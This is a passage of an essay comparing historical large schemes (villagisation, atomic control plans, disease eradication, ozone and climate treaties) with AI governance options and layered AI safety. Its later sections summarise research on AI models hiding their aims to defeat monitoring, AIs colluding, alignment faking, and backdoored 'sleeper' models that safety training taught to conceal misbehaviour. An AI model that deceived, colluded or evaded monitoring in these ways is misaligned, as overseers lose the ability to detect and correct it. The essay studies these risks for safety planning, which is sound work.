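Harvests fell, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere said that the 1.2 billion shillings spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family. But there was also a drought and a sharp rise in oil prices, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the move to villages caused. Primary school enrolment rose greatly in the same decade, partly because it is easier to build a school for people who live close together. Correcting the mistake was harder than making it, because the old houses were gone and a full reversal would have meant moving millions of people a second time.

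The pivotal act comes closest of the AI proposals to meeting Scott's conditions, because a small, confident group would use force on people who could not resist. A compute treaty also depends on legibility, since it reduces dangerous AI to chips and FLOP that inspectors can count. Governments could also misuse their new powers to monitor people. But the treaty would not reorganise how millions of families live, and people in democracies could campaign against it.

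Scott chose his cases because they had failed, so they cannot show how often large schemes fail. They are better evidence about what makes a failure severe.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. When the larger problems became clear, people had built suburbs and industries around the car.

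Better forecasts would be of limited help. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects of a technology become visible only after people have used it, expanded it and built it into their economic and social lives.

Collingridge's remedy was to assume that any decision might be wrong and to prefer options that are cheap to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly, and it should do little harm before they fix it. A simple formula puts his conditions together:

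cost of a mistake = yearly harm × (years to notice + years to correct) + cost of the correction

Suppose a government is choosing between one giant power project and several small ones. The giant project is worth $300 million if the forecasts are right, and the small ones are worth $200 million. If the forecasts are wrong, either choice does $50 million of harm a year. With the giant project, the government needs ten years to notice and correct the mistake, plus $200 million to undo it, for a total cost of $700 million. With the small projects, it needs two years and $20 million, for a total cost of $120 million.

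If the forecasts have a 5% chance of being wrong, the giant project is the better choice, with an average value of $250 million against $184 million for the small projects. At 30%, the giant project's average value falls to zero, while the small projects are still worth $104 million. The two choices are equal at about 15%. A government can therefore be right to choose something it can't easily undo, but only if it has good reason to be confident in its forecasts.

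The formula leaves out who gets to say that something has gone wrong. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling connect Collingridge's work to questions about accountability and how the public can take part in decisions about technology.

### A reversibility checklist for AI

Five questions cover the parts of the formula and the matter of who decides. The answers for the compute pause assume the MIRI draft.

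| Question | Pivotal act | Global compute pause | Universal basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would people notice a mistake soon? | Perhaps not until it was too late | Partly: inspectors may find breaches, but lost benefits are hard to measure | Yes, in figures for prices, jobs and poverty |
| How much harm could it do first? | Possibly human extinction | Delayed benefits, or far worse if a hidden project succeeds | Wasted money and higher prices |
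| How quickly could people change it? | Only as fast as the group allowed | At once for an emergency change to a limit; after 12 months for leaving | In the next budget |
| What would undoing it cost? | New chips and factories, if the act destroyed them | Fairly little, while the chips still exist | Little, if the old benefits still exist |
| Who could order the change? | The group, or its AI | The United States and China together | An elected legislature |

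The pause scores well mainly because governments could lift it. Developers could then resume training, having lost time, investment and perhaps some skilled staff. If governments skipped the pause and somebody built a superintelligence that escaped control, it would be too late to pause. This difference is a good reason to wait, provided people learn something useful in the meantime.

But if members keep their chips so that they can end the pause quickly when the treaty has served its purpose, a cheat can break it just as quickly. Dismantling the chips and factories would slow a cheat down, but it would also make the pause much harder to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

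The pivotal act scores badly on every question on the checklist. Its supporters could fairly answer that the checklist should also cover carrying on as before. Developers who keep training more powerful models also take steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights that anyone can copy. If the choice were between a risky act and near-certain disaster, a poor score would not be enough to reject the act. The comparison counts most heavily against the act if a pause is also possible.

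A basic income is the easiest to reverse, but that is not always an advantage. Someone with no wages needs to know that the payment will still arrive in ten years. A legislature might therefore protect the payment itself while leaving the amount and the taxes that fund it easy to adjust.

### The bias towards leaving things alone

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method of small steps suits only a stable world. He argued that officials can rely on it if present policies work fairly well, and if the problems and the ways of dealing with them stay much the same. If a policy is bad, a slight change to it produces another bad policy. Dror also worried that officials who disliked change would use Lindblom's article as an excuse to avoid it.

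AI does not fit Dror's description of a stable world well. If models keep improving at the pace METR estimated, officials may not learn much about the next generation from their experience with the last one.

Lindblom replied that small steps need not be slow. A government that raises a tax by 5% every year will double it in a little over 14 years, which may be sooner than it could win a fight to double it at once, but it has to keep raising it. *Lindblom’s lament* points out that Lindblom paid little attention to the possibility that governments would do nothing, although political institutions and people's habits of thought favour the status quo.

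He also expected bargaining between groups to catch what officials missed. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he believed that every important value or interest had a watchdog. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967) that the outcome would instead reflect the interests of the most powerful groups, and that poor and unorganised people would have little influence. By this argument, bargaining over AI policy would favour AI companies, which can afford lobbyists in every capital, over people not yet born, who have none.

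Etzioni offered *mixed scanning* as a compromise. He compared it to watching the weather with two satellite cameras. One covers the whole sky without much detail, and the other examines places where the first finds something suspicious. Photographing everything in detail would produce more pictures than anyone could study, while looking closely only where storms had formed before would miss one that formed somewhere new.

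In policy, this means making a few fundamental decisions after a broad look at the options and many small decisions within them. Etzioni's example was American military spending, which jumped from about 5% of national output in 1950 to about 10% in 1951 because of the Korean War and stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. Someone who studied only the later budgets would see small adjustments and miss the decision that made them possible.

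For AI, a government could change things such as reporting rules in small steps, while regularly reviewing whether large training runs should continue at all. This suits AI better than Lindblom's method, because the review might catch a danger that had not yet caused any incidents. The hard part is deciding how often to hold the review. Every five years would be too slow if the shorter AI timelines are right, and every month would leave officials little time for anything else.

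### When every attempt counts

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, doubted that planners could learn by trial and error, even from modest measures. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), they described *wicked problems*, such as crime and poverty, which have no agreed definition and no clear point at which they are solved. They argued that every attempt to solve one is a "one-shot operation", because it changes people's lives in ways planners cannot undo. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then put the neighbourhood back. Attempts to repair the damage create further wicked problems.

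If they are right, the layered approach is harder to correct than it sounds. A student who spends six years under a failed school reform does not get those years back when the government repeals it. Planners can rarely undo all of a plan's effects, but they can often limit how much permanent harm it does. A government that tries the reform in twenty schools harms fewer students than one that tries it everywhere, and it still has other schools to compare them with.

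Rittel and Webber also warned that small improvements can make larger changes harder. An office that computerises its paperwork may save money, but the better the new system works, the more it costs to reorganise the office later. Safety rules for AI could have a similar effect. If they made today's models more reliable, more hospitals and banks would depend on those models, and a government that later wanted to halt AI development would meet more opposition.

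## Past schemes compared: the atom, malaria, smallpox and the atmosphere

Scott's cases were all failures, so comparing similar schemes with different results shows more about why some succeed. After 1945, governments tried to put atomic energy under one world authority and later settled for narrower treaties. They failed to eradicate malaria but did eradicate smallpox. They also signed one treaty that is healing the ozone layer and another that did little to slow global warming.

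### Two American plans for the atom

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

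Most people's first idea was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected inspection as the only safeguard. Making fuel for power stations involves much the same steps as making explosives for bombs, so a country could do most of the work for a bomb while keeping its promises. One large uranium plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and few good scientists would want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

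The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (UN) that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The authority's monopoly would make inspection much easier, because any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The scheme was feasible only because uranium was the one natural material that could sustain a chain reaction.

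Barnard and colleagues also planned for the authority's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm everyone without gaining a great lead. Until the plants were spread out, most would be in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), in its section on the transition, assured Americans that a breakdown during that period would leave them in a favourable position. This American advantage gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the plan.

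President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present American policy to the UN. Baruch kept the authority but added enforcement. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no country able to veto it. He warned that a government might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

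| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and dangerous plants | The authority owns them | The authority controls them, with a larger role for private industry | Countries keep them |
| Violations | Early warning, so others can respond | Punishment without a veto, possibly including atomic attack | National courts punish offenders, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months |

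### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a historical study with lessons for AI, that there were more than enough causes to make the plan fail.

One cause was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium deposits and the secrecy of its research, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. If the Americans had then abandoned the plan, they would still have had their bombs, along with what they had learned about Soviet uranium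 and research.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a trade-off between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb. Stalin also did not want foreign inspectors, and from August 1945 he was committed to building his own bomb. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

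American support was shallow too. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected the United States to stay ahead for years. Secrecy also left them badly informed. A war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Saving it might have taken something as drastic as Stalin dying in 1945, or two equally strong superpowers. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

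### "One world or none"

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought international control was the only alternative to destruction. In 1946 their new organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, published *One World or None*, a book of essays that sold 100,000 copies. The scientists argued that there was no atomic secret to protect, because any technically advanced country could build a bomb, and that no defence would be good enough when one aircraft could destroy a city. Albert Einstein wrote that there was "only one way out", an organisation above nations that could stop any of them from waging war (Teaching Social Studies, *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*).

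The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), an introduction to a new edition of *One World or None*, finds the book's technical forecasts better than its political ones. One contributor predicted cruise missiles and saw how hard it would be to shoot missiles down. None of the contributors expected a long stand-off between two superpowers. The world survived while divided into sovereign states, several of them with nuclear weapons, so neither outcome in the book's title came about.

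The world's survival is weak evidence that the scientists exaggerated the danger. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1946, the world would have had a 45% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war (0.99⁸⁰). At 0.5% a year, the chance would have been 67%. The scientists were wrong to think there were only two possibilities, but the third may have been as dangerous as they thought.

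### Bertrand Russell's threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted a world government, and he was prepared to use the American atomic monopoly to get one. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States lead an alliance and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet government still refused after having time to think it over, he believed war would be justified. In a later address he imagined telling the Russians, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you".

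Scholars still argue about what Russell was recommending. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, says he proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, largely agrees but thinks this makes the proposal sound too mild, because Russell meant the West to carry out the threat if it failed. In public, Russell mostly recommended threatening war when he thought there was a reasonable chance that the Russians would give in. But in a private 1948 letter he wrote that he did not expect them to yield without war. Perkins considers that morally equivalent to recommending war. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996).

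The reasoning was less reckless than it sounds. Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed a tenth as many people as a later war in which both sides had large arsenals. If the Russians had an even chance of giving in, the expected deaths from making the threat would have been 5% of those in the later war. Anyone who thought the chance of that later war was above 5% had a reason to make the threat, and Russell thought it was much higher.

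The plan was much weaker in practice. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and knew little about where Soviet atomic facilities were. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that the Soviet Union would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year and that millions would have died. Bombing alone would not have stopped Soviet scientists from starting again. A monopoly on the most powerful weapon did not let the Americans dictate terms, which is a problem for anyone who expects a lead in AI to give its holder that power.

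### The partial agreements that followed

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments tried to control less. The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) calls the agency much weaker. The agency inspects peaceful nuclear work but does not own the world's uranium. Three kinds of treaty then dealt with separate parts of the problem.

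| Agreement | What it limited | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Tests underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to more countries | The five existing arsenals, apart from a promise to negotiate |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | The number of warheads on each missile |

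The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the air for years. It did little to slow weapons development, because the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number now at nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, as did the cost of a weapons programme and the superpowers' protection of their allies. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

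SALT I did not stop the arms race. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the world total rose from about 40,000 warheads in 1972 to about 70,000 in 1986. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the SALT talks prepared the way for later reductions. The talks probably helped, since officials learned how to count and verify missiles, but the biggest cuts came as the Cold War ended. By January 2026 the total had fallen to about 12,187.

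These gains are fragile. New START, the last treaty limiting the number of nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, DW reported. The number of warheads available for use is rising again. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree at their review conference in May, as they had in 2015 and 2022.

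Signore Galilei concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this, but feasible measures may still be too weak. Having nine nuclear powers is much better than having 25 as long as deterrence works, but deterrence might not work on a misaligned superintelligence.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for AI

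Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is encouraging for supporters of a treaty. A proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to give them up, which few people would have predicted two years earlier.

Their other lessons are mostly warnings. Some of the plan's supporters dropped the idea when they could not get an agreement on their own terms. Baruch changed the Acheson–Lilienthal plan partly out of vanity, refusing to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He then spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which would hardly have mattered, because if a great power had broken the treaty, the other countries could have gone to war with or without a vote.

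They also criticise the consultants for relying on an unproven technical fix. The consultants hoped that adding another form of uranium or plutonium to reactor fuel would make it very hard to use in bombs. Other scientists doubted this as soon as the plan became public, and they were right. An AI treaty could repeat the mistake by depending on a method of monitoring chips that does not yet work.

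In several ways, AI looks harder to control than the atom was. Private companies lead its development, many more people understand it, and it is already useful throughout the economy. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. AI also hasn't had a disaster like Hiroshima that makes the danger plain to everyone. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

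They caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore put more weight on how people behaved during the negotiations than on the negotiations' failure. The compute treaty drafted in 2025 would face the same dispute over who gives up what first, and it relies heavily on inspection, which the 1946 consultants thought would fail if used alone.

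### Malaria: one insecticide and a deadline

Disease campaigns avoid some of these difficulties, because no government wants to keep smallpox as a bargaining chip, but they can still fail. In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT. Many malaria-carrying mosquitoes rest on a wall after biting, where the DDT kills them.

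A calculation shows why experts were so hopeful. The malaria parasite must develop inside a mosquito for about 12 days before the mosquito can infect anyone. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, 28% live that long (0.9¹²). If spraying cuts daily survival to 70%, only 1.4% live that long (0.7¹²), and those few have less time left to bite. Together, these effects reduce transmission about seventyfold.

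Where one case of malaria would otherwise lead to ten more, spraying on this scale would cut that to about 0.14, and the disease would die out. But in the worst-affected parts of Africa, where one case might lead to 200 more, spraying would only cut that to about three, and the disease would continue. The WHO left most of tropical Africa out of the programme.

The malaria campaign had a deadline because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT. Scientists in Greece had found resistant mosquitoes by 1951. The WHO's experts concluded that each country should spray everywhere for a few years to eliminate the parasite before resistance spread, then stop spraying and treat the last cases. This plan was a sensible response to resistance, but it had to work the first time.

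India nearly eliminated malaria. It had an estimated 75 million cases a year around 1950 and recorded only about 100,000 in 1965. Then resistance spread, DDT ran short, and rural clinics missed too many of the remaining cases. By 1976 India was recording about 6.5 million cases. The WHO had given up on worldwide eradication in 1969. Many countries had also let their malaria research and training decline because they expected the disease to disappear.

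The programme still did much good. Some 37 countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas, had eliminated malaria by 1978, and even when cases in India peaked again in 1976, there were far fewer than before the spraying. Aiming for permanent control might have preserved more of those gains, though it would probably have attracted less money.

### Smallpox: a fixed goal and a changing method

The WHO's main campaign against smallpox started in 1967, when the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. The last naturally acquired case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

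Smallpox was a much easier target.

| | Malaria | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Through mosquitoes | From person to person |
| Finding cases | Many carriers have no symptoms | Nearly every patient has an obvious rash |
| After recovery | People can catch it again | Survivors are usually immune for life |
| Main tool | Repeated spraying of every house | One vaccination, which protects for years |
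| Checking the work | Blood tests | A scar on the arm |
| Resistance | Mosquitoes evolved it | The virus never escaped the vaccine |

Good tools also helped the smallpox campaign. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a new forked needle made each batch last about four times as long. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses to a campaign directed by an American, Donald Henderson.

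The campaign began with a plan to vaccinate at least 80% of people. If each patient infects *R* others when nobody is immune, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population passes

1 − 1/*R*

For smallpox, *R* was about 5, which gives a threshold of 80%. But the formula assumes that people mix evenly. A country could reach 80% on average and still have crowded districts where so few people were immune that the virus could keep circulating.

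In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreak stopped even though fewer than half of the region's people had been vaccinated. Henderson's team then made this method, called *surveillance and containment*, central to the campaign. In India, where years of mass vaccination had not ended the disease, health workers began searching house to house in 1973 and found the last Indian case in May 1975. In some South Asian villages, teams vaccinated people by force.

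Smallpox eradication was a single decisive fix in its goal but not in its method. Staff reported cases every week, so they could soon tell whether a new tactic was working, and failure in one district did not ruin the campaign elsewhere. The malaria programme was more rigid, but flexibility alone would probably not have saved it, because organising the sprayers differently would not have given people lifelong immunity or stopped mosquitoes from evolving.

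### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The protocol covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first, rich countries agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and poorer countries got ten more years.

Halving CFC emissions would not have stopped the build-up, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If the air holds 100 units of a gas, gains six a year and loses one, cutting the gain to three only slows the rise. As the evidence grew and companies developed substitutes, members tightened the limits several times. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Later amendments added other chemicals.

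The treaty made this easy. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds them all, without ratifying a new treaty each time. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years. A fund helps poorer countries pay for substitutes, and members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every country has now joined.

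The treaty has removed about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. It has also survived cheating. In 2018, scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Secret AI research would leave no such trace in the air for inspectors to measure.

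### Kyoto and its critics

Ten years after Montreal, governments tried something similar for greenhouse gases. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries agreed to cut emissions to an average of about 5% below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. The countries that stayed met their targets as a group, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry and the 2008 recession. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

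In "Time to ditch Kyoto" (*Nature*, October 2007), Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner argued that the Kyoto Protocol's designers had copied earlier treaties on ozone, acid rain and nuclear weapons. Those treaties dealt with fairly well-defined problems, but the whole economy depended on fossil fuels, and nobody could replace them by setting a target. Prins and Rayner wanted "silver buckshot" instead of a silver bullet, and suggested deals among the fewer than 20 countries that produced most emissions, far more public money for energy research, carbon markets that grew from the bottom up, and more help for people adapting to a warmer climate.

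Kyoto's defenders had good answers. The protocol's first target period had not started when the article appeared. Montreal's first cuts had also been too small, but its members later agreed to stricter ones, and Kyoto's members could do the same. Without limits or a price on emissions, companies would have little reason to buy cleaner technology, and new research could take decades to pay off.

Later events partly supported each side. Solar power became cheap mainly through national subsidies and Chinese mass production, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries choose their own targets, which is closer to what Prins and Rayner wanted. But global emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2015, so combining many smaller measures has not solved the problem either.

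Members could tighten either protocol, so room to adjust cannot by itself explain why Montreal did so much better. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could profit from selling the substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2007 that, by official estimates, the United States would gain far more than it spent on cutting CFCs even if no other country joined. With carbon dioxide, each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. An AI pause might resemble either case. A government that believes superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens has a reason to pause even if others don't, while one that expects to win the race safely has a reason to let others pause first.

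### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases as governments carried them out, except for the Baruch Plan, which they never adopted.

| Case | Scope | Reversibility | Room to adjust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | All dangerous atomic work | Low: nobody could take back shared knowledge | Some: the authority could revise what counted as dangerous | Never adopted; an arms race followed |
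| Partial Test Ban | Tests above ground | High: members can leave with three months' notice | Little | Much less fallout; tests moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of weapons | High: members can leave with three months' notice | Little: reviews often deadlock | Nine nuclear powers, fewer than Kennedy feared |
| SALT I | Missile launchers and defences | High: the launcher limits lasted five years | Good: both sides kept negotiating | More warheads at first, large cuts later |
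| Malaria eradication | One disease, mostly outside tropical Africa | Mixed: spraying could stop, but resistance remained | Little | Gone from 37 countries; returned in others |
| Smallpox eradication | One disease, worldwide | Low, as intended | Good: staff changed the method | Complete success |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Medium: members can relax limits, but factories have changed | Very good | About 99% phased out |
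| Kyoto Protocol | Rich countries' greenhouse gases | High: Canada left | Some: new targets for each period | Targets met, global emissions rose |

The two clearest successes both left people plenty of room to adjust, but they also had unusually good tools and faced no powerful country determined to stop them. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much each advantage contributed.

The table also cannot show how often large schemes succeed, because its cases are famous ones and a different selection would give a different answer. Of its two eradication campaigns, the one against smallpox succeeded and the one against malaria failed. Health workers have also tried to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and yaws, without success, and the campaigns against polio and Guinea worm have missed several deadlines. Veterinarians eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease, in 2011. Including these six campaigns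 changes the success rate from one in two to two in eight. Even if those eight were a random sample, which they are not, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 65%.

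## Layered protection and how layers fail together

Any single AI strategy may well fail, so an obvious precaution is to use several. This layered approach follows the principle of defence in depth, which nuclear power stations also use. The fuel pellets hold in most of the radioactive material, and they sit in sealed metal tubes inside a steel vessel, which is usually inside a concrete building. If the main cooling pumps stop, others start.

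James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, gave the idea its best-known image, the *Swiss cheese model*. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. In Reason's model, the holes open, close and move. Some come from immediate mistakes, such as a nurse picking up the wrong bottle. Others come from what he called *latent conditions*, such as years of understaffing, which can open holes in several slices at once.

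Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this with a "unitary model" of AI safety, in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique. They prefer layers because they doubt that any one technique could be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. AI companies have adopted the idea too. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company is designing systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at the same time.

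### The layers for AI

| Layer | What it does | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes a model less inclined to do harm | The model behaves well only in situations like its training |
| Testing | Finds dangerous abilities and habits before release | Testers don't think of the right test |
| Monitoring | Spots harmful behaviour while the model is working | There is too much activity to check |
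| Security | Keeps thieves out and AI agents inside their limits | The software has flaws nobody knows about |
| Law | Makes companies take precautions | Regulators lack staff or information |
| Resilience | Helps society absorb damage and recover | Hospitals and small towns can't afford good defences |

These layers look very different, but they can fail for the same reason. A model that hid its aims could defeat the first three. A company in a hurry might cut back on testing, monitoring and security at the same time, and lobby against the law that would prevent those cuts.

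### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose an AI system has three layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once. Nuclear engineers have used a simple formula for such *common-cause failures* since the 1970s. If *p* is the chance that a layer fails, β (beta) is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, and *n* is the number of layers, the chance that they all fail is roughly

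β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

In this example, the chance that every layer fails is 0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³, or about 1.07%. The first term is the chance that the common cause occurs, and the second is the chance that each layer fails for its own reason. The total is more than ten times what it would be if the layers were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
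|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.07% | 1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Extra layers reduce only the second part of the formula, so the total never falls below β*p*. With β at 10%, going from three layers to ten barely helps. Halving β to 5% with the same three layers would lower the total to about 0.6%.

A mediocre layer can therefore be valuable if it fails for different reasons than the others. Adding a fourth layer like the other three would reduce the total failure rate from 1.07% to 1.01%. A fourth layer that failed 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 0.32%.

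The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the 13. The one that kept working was air-cooled and stood above the flood.

The formula assumes that failures are accidental, but an attacker looks for the holes and can keep trying. Even if three independent layers together let through only one attempt in a thousand, an attacker who made 1,200 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. AI agents can make that many attempts quickly, and if they share what they learn, one agent's success may let the others get through too.

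### Whether AI safety methods share weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for common causes among seven methods of making AI systems safe. They considered seven conditions in which a method might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for the method, in money or in lost performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.
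- AIs that should check each other collude.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table counts how many of these conditions could defeat each method, according to their summary.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Cost |
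|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 | Low |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | 6 | Low |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | Low |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear | Moderate |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 | Moderate |
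| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the combined work | 2 | High |
| Scientist AI | A new kind of system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear | High |

The three cheap methods share nearly all their weaknesses, mainly because they rely on the same way of training models. Companies under commercial pressure will tend to choose them and may end up with several layers that offer little more protection than one. Dung and Mai suggest using public money to develop the expensive methods and keeping some methods in reserve in case the current ones stop working.

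They also find that debate and representation engineering would complement each other well, because only one condition, the dangerous carry-over of alignment training, could defeat both. That condition could also defeat four of the other five methods.

These are judgements by two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They don't estimate how likely any of the conditions is, so nobody can calculate β from the table. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, ruling out deception and collusion in their summary but not in their discussion. They left out safety tests, monitoring and law, which probably have less in common with training methods than training methods have with each other.

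One experiment provides some evidence that methods can fail together. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Several standard kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One of them, in which researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to, could even teach the models to hide the behaviour better. The experiment does not show how often models would develop such behaviour on their own.

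### Four survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne applied the Swiss cheese model to human survival in "AI Survival Stories" (2025). They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they also mean leaving people alive but unable to control their own future. They describe four ways in which one of the premises could be false, which they call *survival stories*:

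1. **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
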